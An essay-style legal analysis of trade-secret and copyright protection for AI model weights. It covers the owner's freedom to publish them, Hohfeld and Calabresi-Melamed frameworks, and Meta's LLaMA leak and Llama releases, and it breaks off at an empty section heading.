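# The owner's freedom to publish AI model weights, and the limits of trade secrets and copyright as containment

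## What rights does a developer have in model weights?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone who has a copy of them can alter the model and, given enough computing power, run it. Trade-secret law, and perhaps copyright, lets the developer stop other people from taking the weights or passing them on, but neither stops the developer from publishing them.

Some models may have capabilities that would be dangerous if misused, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Containment means keeping these capabilities from people who would misuse them. Property-based containment relies on the developer's private rights, so it depends on owner discretion, meaning the owner's legal freedom to enforce those rights, license them or give them up.

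### Weights and their release

A model's code specifies which calculations the model performs, and its weights are the numbers used in them. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, give a plain-language example of an entry in a weights file: matrix number 5 in layer 3 should contain the values 0.1, 1.2 and so on. A large model has billions of such values, which are set by a training program, rather than by hand, as it processes vast amounts of data. For leading models, this training costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Someone who obtains the finished file does not have to pay for the training.

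Other people can build on a finished model in two main ways. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, which can add abilities (such as better legal drafting or a minority language) or remove the model's refusals. It changes the weights, so it requires either the weights file or the developer's own fine-tuning service. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another to copy the other model's abilities, and it requires only a large supply of those outputs.

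The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others use the model only through its service, such as a chat application or an interface for other programs. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) write in *Unbundling AI Openness* that companies do this to preserve a competitive edge and to curb misuse. Every request passes through the developer's own systems, so the developer can filter requests and shut out users. Henderson and Lemley recount that OpenAI did so when a political action committee used its model to build a "clone" of the presidential candidate Dean Phillips that could talk to voters.

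In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, with or without the training data and code. Many people call such models "open source", but this is usually wrong. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that places few demands on users, whereas Meta, for example, released its Llama models without the training code and under a restrictive licence.

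No developer can undo an open-weight release. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model, and Bengio and colleagues consider deletion a significant barrier to casual misuse, but anyone who has already downloaded the file can keep it or post it elsewhere. The developer cannot see what people do with their copies or make them install a correction, whereas the provider of a closed model can change the version everybody uses.

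Safeguards are also easier to remove from a model whose weights are public. A user can retrain the model until it no longer refuses harmful requests, or delete the parts of the surrounding code that block them. The most promising defence that Bengio and colleagues report is removing dangerous material from the data before training, which prevented harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards. This filtering may also remove some of the model's useful abilities, and other researchers have continued to disable safeguards by retraining models on harmful examples.

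### Weights as trade secrets

The federal definition of a trade secret, in GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (the official text of that part of the US Code), covers all forms of business, scientific and technical information, including compilations, programs and codes, however they are stored. A file of numbers, such as model weights, is easily within that range of information. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court that covers California, lists three elements: the information is actually secret, the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it has economic value because it is secret.

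Secrecy here means that people who could profit from the information do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The weights of a closed model meet this test because users see the model's answers but not the file. However, reverse engineering and independent derivation are proper means, so trade secret law does not stop a rival from training an equally dangerous model from scratch.

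Distillation is a harder case because a company that distills a model copies its behaviour without holding its weights, using answers that the developer itself supplied. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models, yet Henderson and Lemley describe many datasets and models made this way. The statute's examples of improper means include theft, misrepresentation and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, and a customer who breaks the terms of service has not obviously done any of these. A dangerous ability could therefore spread while the trade secret in the weights remained intact.

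A developer must take reasonable measures to protect the secret, but they need not be perfect. Confidentiality agreements, limits on which employees can reach the file and ordinary computer security would normally count. Bengio and colleagues found that some developers commit to securing weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. They also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. A developer can therefore satisfy a court that it took reasonable care and still lose its weights to a foreign intelligence service.

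Economic value is the easiest element to show. A competitor with the file could sell the same service the next day without paying for training. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, calls weights "very likely core AI trade secrets". It is hard to see which element a defendant would contest for a closed model.

The European Union's test is close to the American one. *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) defines a trade secret as information that people in the relevant field do not generally know or have ready access to, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret.

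Trade secret law gives the owner a claim for misappropriation. Broadly, a person misappropriates a trade secret by acquiring it through improper means, or by disclosing or using it without the owner's consent after obtaining it improperly or under a duty of secrecy. Someone who acquires the secret from a thief, and has reason to know it, is also liable. An engineer who takes the weights, a hacker who copies them and a website operator who knowingly hosts the stolen file could all be sued. A federal court can order them to stop and award damages for the owner's loss and for their unjust gains. If they acted wilfully and maliciously, the court can add up to twice that sum. The same chapter of the federal code makes it a crime to steal a trade secret knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government.

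The right also gives some protection against the state. American courts treat trade secrets as private property, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not publish pesticide data that Monsanto had handed over under a promise of secrecy. Hattingh concludes that a law forcing AI companies to reveal their secrets may count as a taking of property if the companies reasonably expected them to stay secret.

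### Copyright in weights

Copyright would give the developer control that doesn't depend on secrecy. Under section 106 in GovInfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, a copyright owner has the exclusive rights to copy a work, prepare derivative works from it and distribute copies to the public, and to authorize others to do the same. The remaining rights, which concern public performance and display, hardly matter for a file of numbers. If weights qualified for copyright, downloading the file would be copying, posting it would be distribution, and a fine-tuned version would probably be a derivative work. The developer would keep the copyright after an open-weight release, just as a novelist keeps the copyright after a novel is published.

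It is unsettled whether weights qualify for copyright, because American copyright requires a human author. In March 2023 the US Copyright Office announced that it would not register works that a machine produces automatically, without creative input from a person. It compared prompting an AI system to giving instructions to a commissioned artist, because a prompt identifies what the person wants and the machine determines how to carry it out.

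The courts have backed the requirement. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that only human beings can be authors. It said people can still hold copyright in works they make with the help of AI, but did not decide how much AI help would rule that out. The law firm Bilzin Sumberg reports that the Supreme Court declined this year to review the ruling. However, both the guidance and the ruling concern what AI systems produce, and neither settles the copyright status of the weights themselves. As late as August 2026, the position paper *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found no settled precedent and considered copyright in weights unlikely. It warned that open-source licences are fundamentally copyright licences, so if nobody owns a copyright in the weights, it is unclear what rights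 such a licence grants.

Henderson and Lemley make the fullest argument against copyright protection. They argue that developers choose the data and the training method, but the training process determines the individual numbers, much as an image generator determines the brushwork. The developer's contribution is therefore at least as abstract as a prompt writer's. They also argue that weights are entirely functional, and that copyright does not extend to a process, system or method of operation.

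Courts protect object code, the ones and zeros into which a computer translates a program, even though nobody can read it, so one could argue that being unreadable should not disqualify weights either. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* also compares weights to object code. Henderson and Lemley distinguish the two by origin, since object code, unlike weights, derives from a text that a programmer wrote.

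Their argument seems the stronger one under current law, but it may not hold for every model. They concede that developers have some control over the result, and mention researchers who trained models to take particular political viewpoints. A court might find enough human creativity in a dataset carefully assembled for such a purpose, and more readily for a small fine-tuned model than for a general one.

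Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi (2024), in *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression*, doubt that weights have a valid author but think the EU's database right, which is separate from copyright, could arguably cover them. That right rewards investment in assembling a collection of data, so the lack of a human author would not matter.

Model weights may also be subject to other people's copyrights, because models can memorize passages from their training data. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, ask whether the weights then contain a legal "copy" of the memorized work. (Lemley discloses that he has represented AI developers in some of the related lawsuits.) A Munich court held in November 2025 that OpenAI's ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics, while the English High Court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not contain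 copies of Getty's pictures. US courts have not yet faced the question, but the Copyright Office considers anything contained in the weights a fixed copy. If American judges agreed, every download of such a model would make a new copy, which fair use might or might not excuse. A songwriter could then object to a developer's release of the weights for reasons unrelated to the model's dangers.

Trade-secret law protects a developer's control over model weights well, but only while the weights are secret. Copyright may not apply to weights at all, though if it does, it would continue to protect them after publication.

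### The case for relying on the owner

Property-based containment still has considerable advantages. A developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model stands to lose its lead over competitors if the weights leak, so it has reason to guard them before anyone has shown that they are dangerous. A regulator that had to prove a hazard before acting would often be late, because evidence about the risks of AI tends to emerge slowly. Commercial secrecy protects the weights whether or not the model is hazardous, and the company pays for it.

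The developer is also in the best position to notice a theft, because it runs or rents the servers, can log access to the weights, and knows which employees have that access. If it detects a theft, its lawyers can ask a court for an order without first persuading an agency to investigate.

The record so far is thin but consistent with this view. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That may reflect good security, or thefts that nobody noticed or disclosed. The owner's position is weaker against the most capable thieves, partly because companies lack the classified threat intelligence that governments hold. A lawsuit is also of little use against a foreign spy agency. The federal statute applies to conduct abroad only if the offender is an American person or organization, or if someone committed an act in furtherance of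 the offence in the United States. Once a stolen file has spread to people the owner cannot identify, a court order against the original thief will not bring it back. Property rights therefore contribute to containment mainly by giving the owner a reason to keep the file safe.

A company's reason for keeping model weights secret is commercial, and it lasts only as long as secrecy is worth more to the company than what it could gain by releasing them. Containment that depends on this reason may fail once the company no longer wants secrecy.

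## Why may the owner publish what others may not take?

A developer can publish its own weights without breaking trade-secret or copyright law, because both forbid certain acts only when people do them without the owner's permission.

### Consent in the trade-secret statute

The federal trade-secret statute, chapter 90 of Title 18, creates a civil claim and two crimes, and all three depend on what the owner allowed.

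The civil claim requires misappropriation. In the official text on GovInfo, section 1839 limits this to a trade secret "of another", and a disclosure or use counts only if it is "without express or implied consent". A developer that posts its own weights does not misappropriate them, because the secret is its own and it has consented. Since consent can be implied, a developer that lets its partners share the file without objecting may also lose its claim against them.

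Section 1836 allows "an owner" of the trade secret to bring a civil claim. A hospital that fears an engineered virus, or a bank that fears a cyberattack, owns no rights in the weights, so it cannot sue under this section, however strong its evidence of the danger.

The definition of "owner" includes anyone who rightfully holds a licence in the secret. If a developer promised a cloud company exclusive use of a model and then published the weights, the cloud company might argue that it was also an owner and that the developer had disclosed a secret belonging partly to someone else. The definition leaves room for that argument, but the cloud company would be protecting its own business and could accept payment to drop its objection.

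WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, reproduces the criminal provisions. Section 1831, on economic espionage, applies to people who intend or know that their offence will benefit a foreign government. Section 1832 covers the theft of trade secrets more generally. Both forbid copying, uploading or transmitting a secret "without authorization", among other acts.

A developer that releases open weights uploads and transmits the file, and may know that a foreign ministry will download it. An engineer who knowingly sent that ministry the same file without permission could go to prison for up to 15 years under section 1831. The developer commits no crime under that section because it authorized the upload.

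The two sections do not specify whose authorization counts, but it could hardly be anyone's but the owner's. The treatise chapter *§ 5.03 Analysis of the Act* lists action "without authorization of the owner" among the things the government must prove for both crimes. Section 1832 also requires intent to benefit someone other than the owner, and knowledge or intent that the owner will be harmed. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) likewise describes a thief who knows that the owner will be injured.

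State law changes little. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Trade Secrets*, it also lets owners sue people who misappropriate their secrets. The federal statute leaves those state remedies in place, but they belong to the owner, so they cannot be used against the owner.

### Permission in copyright

If weights qualify for copyright at all, section 106 of Title 17 gives the developer the exclusive rights "to do and to authorize" acts such as copying, so someone who downloads the weights with the developer's permission does not infringe that copyright.

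According to the House committee report that GovInfo prints beneath the section, Congress added the word "authorize" to settle the liability of people who contribute to infringement by others. One of the report's examples is a person who lawfully acquires a copy of a film and then rents it out for unauthorized public showings. The word should therefore not be read as a congressional endorsement of publication.

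The same report describes the distribution right as control over the first public distribution of a copy, whether by sale, gift, loan or rental. An owner who gives a work away therefore exercises the right as much as one who sells it. Section 106 does not require an owner to withhold a work because readers might misuse it.

### Claims, powers and duties

People often treat several different legal relations as one when they explain the owner's freedom by saying that the weights are its property and it has a right to do what it likes with them. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld separated these relations in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913), where he complained that lawyers used the word "right" for all of them.

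In his terms, a landowner has a claim that a stranger stay off the land, which means the stranger has a duty to stay off. The landowner also has a privilege of entering, which means only that the landowner has no duty to stay off. A power is the ability to change such relations by one's own choice, for example by transferring or abandoning property.

A developer with secret weights has claims against people who might steal or leak them. It has the power to waive those claims, for one customer by licensing the weights or for everyone by publishing them. It has no duty under either statute to keep anyone out, because in Hohfeld's scheme every duty corresponds to somebody's claim, and neither statute gives members of the public a claim that the weights stay secret.

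Publishing a trade secret goes further than abandoning a tangible object, which is Hohfeld's example. Someone who picks up an abandoned watch can become its new owner and exclude everybody else, but publication ends the secrecy, so nobody can own the trade secret afterwards.

His analysis also shows that an owner can lose its privilege and still keep its claims. He imagines a man, X, who owns a salad and has contracted with Y never to eat it. X has lost the privilege of eating the salad as far as Y is concerned, but he still has a claim that Y not eat it. A legislature could likewise forbid a developer to publish its model weights without removing any of the developer's claims against thieves.

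The owner may publish the weights only where no law imposes a duty not to, and the fact that others may not take them does not show that no such duty exists. Hohfeld criticized judges for a similar mistake in the other direction, when they inferred from one person's liberty that other people had a duty not to interfere. He wrote that whether such a duty should exist was a question of justice and policy. Whether developers should have a duty not to publish is the same kind of question.

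### Five ways for one model to get out

Suppose a company has trained a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The company is the sole owner of the weights, has protected them carefully, and has promised nobody exclusive use of them. The model could reach the public in five ways.

| How the model gets out | Who can sue | Ground | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacker copies the file | The developer | Acquiring a secret by improper means | Injunction, damages, sometimes seizure |
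| An employee posts the file | The developer | Disclosure in breach of a duty of secrecy | Injunction, damages |
| A licensee passes the file on | The developer | Disclosure in breach of a duty of secrecy; breach of the licence | Injunction, damages or a royalty |
| A customer distills the model | The developer | Breach of the terms of service; a trade-secret claim is doubtful | Contract damages, perhaps an injunction |
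| The board votes to publish | Nobody | None | None |

The developer has its strongest remedies against the hacker. If the hacker would evade an ordinary order, a federal court can have the property containing the secret seized without warning. The court must first find that the hacker has the secret and would hide or destroy it if given notice. Law-enforcement officers carry out the seizure, and the court keeps any storage device off the internet until a hearing, normally within seven days. Seizure could work well against a hacker in the United States who has the file on a hard drive, but it would achieve little once he had posted the file.

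The employee had lawful access to the file, so the developer would rely on the duty of secrecy in the employment contract. An employee who thought the model was dangerous would have some protection under section 1833, which gives immunity for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That immunity would not cover posting the weights publicly. Even then, an employer that never told the employee about the immunity cannot collect extra damages or attorney fees from that employee under the federal statute.

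A company that licenses a model to run on its own computers might publish the weights after agreeing to keep them confidential. Because the statute counts a licence holder as an owner, the company might claim that it disclosed its own secret. That defence looks weak, since the company received the weights under a duty to protect them. If weights qualify for copyright, the developer could also sue for unlicensed copying and distribution.

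In exceptional circumstances that would make an injunction unfair, a court can let a wrongdoer keep using a trade secret in return for a reasonable royalty. The royalty might fully compensate the developer, but it would not help contain the weights.

A customer who distills the model never holds the weights file, so the developer's best claim is for breach of contract, if its terms forbid distillation. A customer who used false names to get around a ban might also have committed "misrepresentation", which the statute lists as an improper means. The developer would still have to show that the customer had acquired a secret, and it's hard to call the model's answers secret when the developer supplies them to anyone with an account.

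Copyright probably offers little protection against distillation. According to the House report, a derivative work infringes only if it incorporates some portion of the original, so a musical composition inspired by a novel would not normally infringe. A distilled model has its own weights, which may reproduce none of the original model's weights even if the two models behave alike. If the customer then publishes the new model, the people who download it will usually have no agreement with the original developer.

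The board vote differs from all of these because the board can consent on the company's behalf. A chief executive who uploaded the weights against the board's instructions would be in much the same position as the disloyal employee. After a valid vote, people who download the weights have the company's permission, so the company has no one to sue for taking them. A person harmed by misuse of the model might have a claim in tort (the law of civil wrongs), but it would not be a claim to have the weights kept secret.

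### After publication

A developer loses trade secret protection for whatever it publishes. Justice Blackmun, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, explained that the extent of the property right depends on how far the owner protects the secret from disclosure. An owner who discloses it publicly, or to people with no obligation of confidentiality, ends the right.

Monsanto's data would have remained useful to the company after disclosure, for instance for developing new products. Blackmun considered this irrelevant because the value of the property right lay in the advantage of having data that competitors lacked. A developer that publishes its weights can likewise keep selling access to the model, but it has no trade-secret claim against a competitor that offers the same model at half the price.

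The developer loses trade secret protection only for what it discloses. Its training data, its code and the weights of its unreleased models can all remain secret. But it cannot regain protection for what it published, even if it discovers a dangerous ability a week later and asks everyone to delete the file.

If the weights leak against the owner's will, the owner can still sue the thief, who took the file while it was secret, and anyone who knowingly uses the stolen copy. Someone who obtained the file by accident can also be liable for using it if they learned that it was a trade secret before materially changing their position. But as the file spreads, a court may find that the information has become generally known and is no longer secret.

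Any copyright in the weights survives publication, but the developer has to exercise it through a licence. The House report notes that an owner can divide the exclusive rights indefinitely, so a developer could permit copying but withhold permission for some kinds of modification. Meta, for example, attached conditions to its Llama releases. If there is no copyright, such conditions can bind people only if they are part of a contract.

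In either case the owner decides whether to enforce its terms. A licence may deter a company that has lawyers and a reputation to protect. Someone planning an attack is already willing to break more serious laws, and can carry it out with a copy of the file the owner provided.

### Independent development

The federal statute treats independent derivation as a proper means, so a rival is still free to train an equally dangerous model from scratch. The U.S. Supreme Court stated the same rule for state trade-secret law in *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974), describing independent invention and reverse engineering (working backwards from a finished product) as "fair and honest means" of discovery.

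The rule follows from the purpose of a trade-secret claim, which is to protect the owner against people who obtain or spread its information wrongfully, not to keep everyone else ignorant. A rival that hires its own researchers and pays for its own training run has wronged nobody, even if its model is equally good at finding software flaws.

Unlike the holder of a trade secret, a patent holder can stop even someone who invents the same thing independently. In return, the patent holder must explain the invention to the public, and the protection expires after a fixed term. Giving the same power to the holder of a secret would let the first company to build something exclude everyone else indefinitely without revealing how it worked. Rivals could not check whether they were about to infringe, because they could not see the secret.

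Copyright would not help either. It protects against copying, and a separately trained model need not contain any part of the first one.

Each independent developer therefore owns its weights and can publish them. If five companies separately train models with the same dangerous ability, any one of them can publish its weights without the others' consent. That makes the ability public, even though the other companies' weights may remain trade secrets because their numerical values are different.

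### Could prosecutors act without the owner?

The state does not have to wait for the owner to act. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges, and under section 1836 of the U.S. Code the Attorney General can seek an injunction against any violation of the trade-secret chapter.

Criminal law adds to property-based containment because the government can prosecute even if the company chooses not to act. A company might prefer to hide a theft from its investors, or might not want to sue a large customer. If it forgave the thief afterwards, that would not obviously undo a completed crime.

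Prosecutors and the Attorney General can act without a lawsuit from the owner, but only against a violation, and a release the owner has authorized is not a violation. A prosecutor could argue that "authorization" means the government's permission. This seems very unlikely to succeed, since the chapter gives owners no procedure for requesting that permission, and every company would need it to publish its own research.

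The rules for criminal trials also leave the choice with the owner. Under section 1835, disclosing information about a trade secret in connection with a prosecution does not waive its protection unless the owner expressly consents to the waiver.

### Is this a gap in the law?

Another objection is that there is no gap, because nobody designed these rights to protect the public from dangerous technology. This seems historically right. IPWatchdog's *Back When the Supreme Court Got It Right On IP* (2024) identifies two policies behind trade-secret law in *Kewanee*: maintaining commercial ethics and encouraging invention. A developer that publishes its own weights goes against neither policy.

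The statute's treatment of third parties supports the objection. Before ordering a surprise seizure, a court must consider how the seizure might harm them. It does not have to consider how many people the stolen information could hurt if it spread.

It would therefore be unfair to call an owner's decision to publish its weights a failure of trade-secret law, which exists to stop others from taking them. The law works like the lock on a pharmacy door, which keeps burglars away from the morphine while prescription rules determine what the pharmacist may hand over. A containment plan that relies on trade-secret law alone has a gap, because it leaves the owner free to publish.

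If trade secret rights and copyright exist to serve the owner, stricter enforcement will only serve the owner better. Limiting what the owner may publish would therefore require a public-law control, meaning a rule that the state enforces regardless of the owner's wishes. Such rules exist for some other kinds of information. For example, secrecy orders can stop inventors from disclosing their own inventions.

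### Secrecy that the owner cannot give away

Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, offer a way to describe what such a limit would change. When interests conflict, as when one person wants to make noise and a neighbour wants silence, the law must first decide who prevails. They call this decision an entitlement. The law must then decide how to protect each entitlement.

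Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, someone can take or destroy it without the holder's consent by paying a price the state sets, as when a government takes land for a park and compensates the owner. If the entitlement is inalienable, the holder may not transfer it, even to a willing buyer.

A developer's control over secret weights is mostly protected by a property rule. Others need the developer's consent, and it can charge any price or nothing. The court-ordered royalty is a small exception that works like a liability rule. Neither rule stops the developer from publishing the weights, so a law that did would have to make secrecy inalienable, at least for some models.

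Calabresi and Melamed define inalienability in terms of sales. An open-weight release is usually free, but their main economic reason for inalienability still applies. A transaction can create externalities, which are harms or benefits to people who took no part in the decision. In their example, a landowner called Taney wants to sell to a polluter, which would reduce the value of the surrounding land. The neighbours could in theory pay Taney not to sell, but there are too many of them, each hopes the others will pay, and finding out what is at stake is costly.

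People whom a model's release might harm have the same difficulty on a much larger scale. They could not realistically identify themselves in advance, agree on the risk, and raise enough money to pay the developer not to release the model.

A liability rule could deal with the problem without a ban. Calabresi and Melamed suggest that the state might tax each sale to a polluter by the estimated cost to the neighbours. A similar charge on open-weight releases would let a developer publish if it thought the benefits were worth the price. But someone would have to estimate the harm from misuse that may never happen, by people nobody has identified, and the estimate might be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Calabresi and Melamed argue that when the state cannot measure an external cost objectively enough, it must either ignore the cost or forbid the transaction. They mainly had in mind moral offence,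 such as distress at seeing another person sold into slavery, but they accept that other costs can be equally hard to value.

Their argument does not by itself justify a ban on publishing weights. They call a ban on sales to polluters efficient when avoiding the pollution clearly costs less than suffering it. Nobody can assume the same about open-weight releases in general, because these benefit outsiders, such as students who learn from a free model, as well as harming victims of misuse.

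A ban on publishing weights could remove only the developer's power to release them to everyone and leave its other rights intact. Calabresi and Melamed point out that most entitlements are mixed. Taney's house is under a property rule when a neighbour wants to buy it, under a liability rule when the government needs the land, and inalienable while Taney is drunk. Weights could similarly remain under a property rule against thieves, and the developer could still license them to a customer that agreed to keep them secret.

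Inalienability would forbid a developer to publish its weights, but it would not stop the developer from releasing a dangerous model through carelessness. Section 1839 makes reasonable security measures a condition of having a trade secret, but it does not require anyone to take them. A developer that leaves its weights on an unprotected server may lose its claims, but it does not violate the statute. An effective limit would therefore need to require developers to guard the weights as well as forbid them to publish.

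## What do Meta's Llama releases show?

Meta has used its rights in model weights in opposite ways. In March 2023 it demanded that websites take down its language model LLaMA. Four months later it published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. In April 2026 it launched a new model, Muse Spark, without publishing its weights. Trade-secret and copyright law left all of these decisions to Meta.

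### The leak of LLaMA

Meta was cautious with LLaMA because an earlier release had embarrassed it. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) recounts that Meta's researchers released Galactica, a model trained on scientific texts, in November 2022. Galactica cited research papers that did not exist and described the benefits of eating crushed glass, and the researchers shut it down after three days of criticism. When LLaMA followed in February 2023, outside researchers had to apply for the weights, and Meta offered no commercial licence. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, explained that people "threw vitriol at our face" after the previous release.

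According to *Runaway LLaMA*, Meta offered the model on February 24 to researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organizations who agreed to non-commercial terms. About a week later, a BitTorrent link to the whole package appeared on the message board 4chan. BitTorrent is a system in which users send pieces of a file directly to one another. The leaked models were good for their time and had outscored OpenAI's older GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in a set of tests.

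Meta responded by asserting copyright. Vice reported that GitHub took one user's copy offline after Meta complained, and that the chief executive of Hugging Face warned people not to upload the weights. In Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), a contractor acting for the company asked GitHub on March 20 to remove a repository called llama-dl. The contractor alleged that most of the copies other users had made of the repository also infringed, so GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network.

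The notice calls Meta "the copyright owner and/or the owner of exclusive rights" in LLaMA. It identifies the work only by name and a link to a blog post, without distinguishing the code from the weights or explaining why copyright would cover the weights. GitHub did not have to settle that question, because American copyright law protects a website from liability if it removes material promptly after a notice. A host therefore has little reason to defend a user's upload. This allowed Meta to use a right that may not exist, and no court examined the claim.

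Trade-secret law would have been slower. Meta would have had to sue, probably without knowing who leaked the weights, and show that it had taken reasonable steps to keep them secret while sharing them with outside researchers.

Neither trade secret law nor copyright could bring the leaked model back under Meta's control. A takedown notice works against a company that hosts a file, but BitTorrent lets users share files without one. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Goldman that trying to restrict access to LLaMA "felt a bit like Swiss cheese".

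### The senators' letter

In June 2023 US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley questioned whether Meta should have distributed the model's weights at all. Their US Senate letter (2023) to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the leak regrettable but predictable. They wrote that Meta should have known the model would spread and appeared not to have meaningfully assessed the risk.

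The senators also thought that Meta had done little to make the model refuse harmful requests. When asked to write a note pretending to be someone's son who needed money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA complied. The senators accepted that open models let outside researchers find flaws and can keep a few companies from dominating AI. But they objected that the provider of a centralized model can respond to abuse, whereas a released model "will always be available to bad actors".

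They asked how many researchers had received the weights, what had stopped those researchers from passing them on, and whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's computers instead. They also asked to see any takedown notices and asked whether Meta had a policy on when a model should not be public.

The senators did not accuse Meta of breaking any law by releasing LLaMA. They mentioned that Meta was already under a consent decree with the Federal Trade Commission but did not claim the release had breached it. According to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an "open science-based approach to AI". Six weeks after the letter, Meta published Llama 2.

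### The decision to publish Llama 2

Meta's leaders had learned from the leak how many people wanted the model. LeCun told Goldman that researchers and developers wrote to him, to Zuckerberg and to the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, urging Meta to open it up. A law firm could then train its own specialized version and own the result. The leaders held weekly calls about whether to publish the next model.

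LeCun and Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's research laboratory, favoured releasing the weights. They thought outside developers would improve Llama faster and more cheaply than Meta could alone, at a time when the company seemed far behind its rivals. Other executives asked how Meta could ever charge for something customers were used to getting free. They also worried about the legal consequences if someone used the model for a hacking spree. In Goldman's account, the executives discussed possible harm to outsiders as a legal risk to Meta.

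Zuckerberg consulted people on both sides and then decided. LeCun recalls him saying, "Okay, we're just going to do it." Goldman puts Zuckerberg's share of Meta's votes at about 61% in 2024, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined.

The leak had exposed only the first model's weights, so by publishing Llama 2 Meta gave up secrecy that it could have kept.

### Zuckerberg's reasons

Zuckerberg set out his case, much of it commercial, in "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", a letter published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Companies such as OpenAI sell access to their models, so they would lose customers if they gave their weights away, but Goldman quotes Zuckerberg's claim that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue". He also wanted Meta to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system, as it already did on phones. Apple and Google control the app stores through which Meta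 reaches those users, and their rules had long constrained its products.

Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quotes Zuckerberg's argument that AI development was so competitive that Meta would not give up a large advantage by publishing any one model.

Some observers found this persuasive. Patrick Wendell of Databricks, which offered Llama 3.1 to its own customers, thought Zuckerberg was giving away the core technology to keep one or two companies from controlling access to AI. But Meta expected to spend up to $40 billion on capital investment in 2024, and Abhishek Nagaraj, a business professor at Berkeley, told Goldman that the policy was "hard to justify" in purely economic terms.

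None of the commercial reasons depends on the model being safe. A dangerous model would attract outside developers and weaken a competitor's hold on the market just as a safe one would, at least until the danger led to lawsuits or new laws.

Zuckerberg also expected open models to be safer than closed ones, as long as everybody had access to models of a similar generation. He reasoned that governments and large institutions have more computing power than criminals, so they could run more copies of the same model and keep the criminals in check.

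This argument is plausible for some kinds of misuse. A bank or social network that runs a model on every suspicious message may well be able to catch more fraud than a small gang can produce. The argument is weaker where a single success is enough to cause serious harm. If a model helped someone make a virus, the government's greater computing power would not stop the infection, though it might speed up the search for a vaccine. The argument also depends on the people misusing the model having less computing power than those defending against them, which may not be true of a hostile state.

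Dustin Moskovitz, who founded Facebook with Zuckerberg and later became a major funder of AI safety work, told Goldman that he did not oppose open models in general but did not think it appropriate "to keep releasing ever more powerful versions".

### What the licence controls

Meta kept some claims when it published the weights. It released Llama 2 and its successors under a licence under which Meta keeps ownership of the Llama materials and users own the modifications they make.

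Two restrictions matter most. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission, which Meta can refuse. Goldman describes this restriction as aimed mainly at Meta's large competitors. Everyone must also follow an acceptable-use policy. For Llama 4, Meta forbids spam, fake reviews, impersonation and passing off the model's output as human, among other things, and requires people who build on the model to tell their users about its known dangers.

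Meta can end the licence if a user breaches it. According to ConductAtlas, a service that analyses such agreements, a Llama 3 user must then delete the weights immediately, and the licence specifies no period for fixing the breach. These terms were still in place this summer, as an August revision only moved the documents to new web addresses (ConductAtlas, 2026).

In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had built a military application on an early version of Llama. Meta replied that any use of its models by the army was unauthorized and violated its acceptable-use policy.

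That reply was consistent with the licence, but it gave Meta no way to stop the use. Meta could terminate the licence and demand deletion, but it could not check whether anyone had complied. It could sue for breach of contract, or for copyright infringement if copyright covers weights, but no longer for theft of a trade secret. It would then need to identify the researchers, show that they had accepted the licence, and find a court whose orders they would obey. If the researchers had been using a closed model, Meta could have shut down their account.

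The case shows that a ban on military use in an open-weight licence depends on the cooperation of the army concerned. The report does not show that Llama gave the Chinese army anything important. The model was old, and China had alternatives from its own AI industry.

The licence seems to have worked better in another case. According to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*, an undated online article, Meta sent a legal notice to an open-source project called Heretic about modified versions of Llama, and the project removed them from the repositories it controlled. If the article is right, Meta still asserts its rights over models it has released, and can get an identifiable project to comply without a lawsuit.

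The 700-million-user clause is even easier to enforce, because few companies have that many users and Meta knows who they are. The licence therefore protects Meta's commercial position much more reliably than it prevents misuse.

### The Frontier AI Framework

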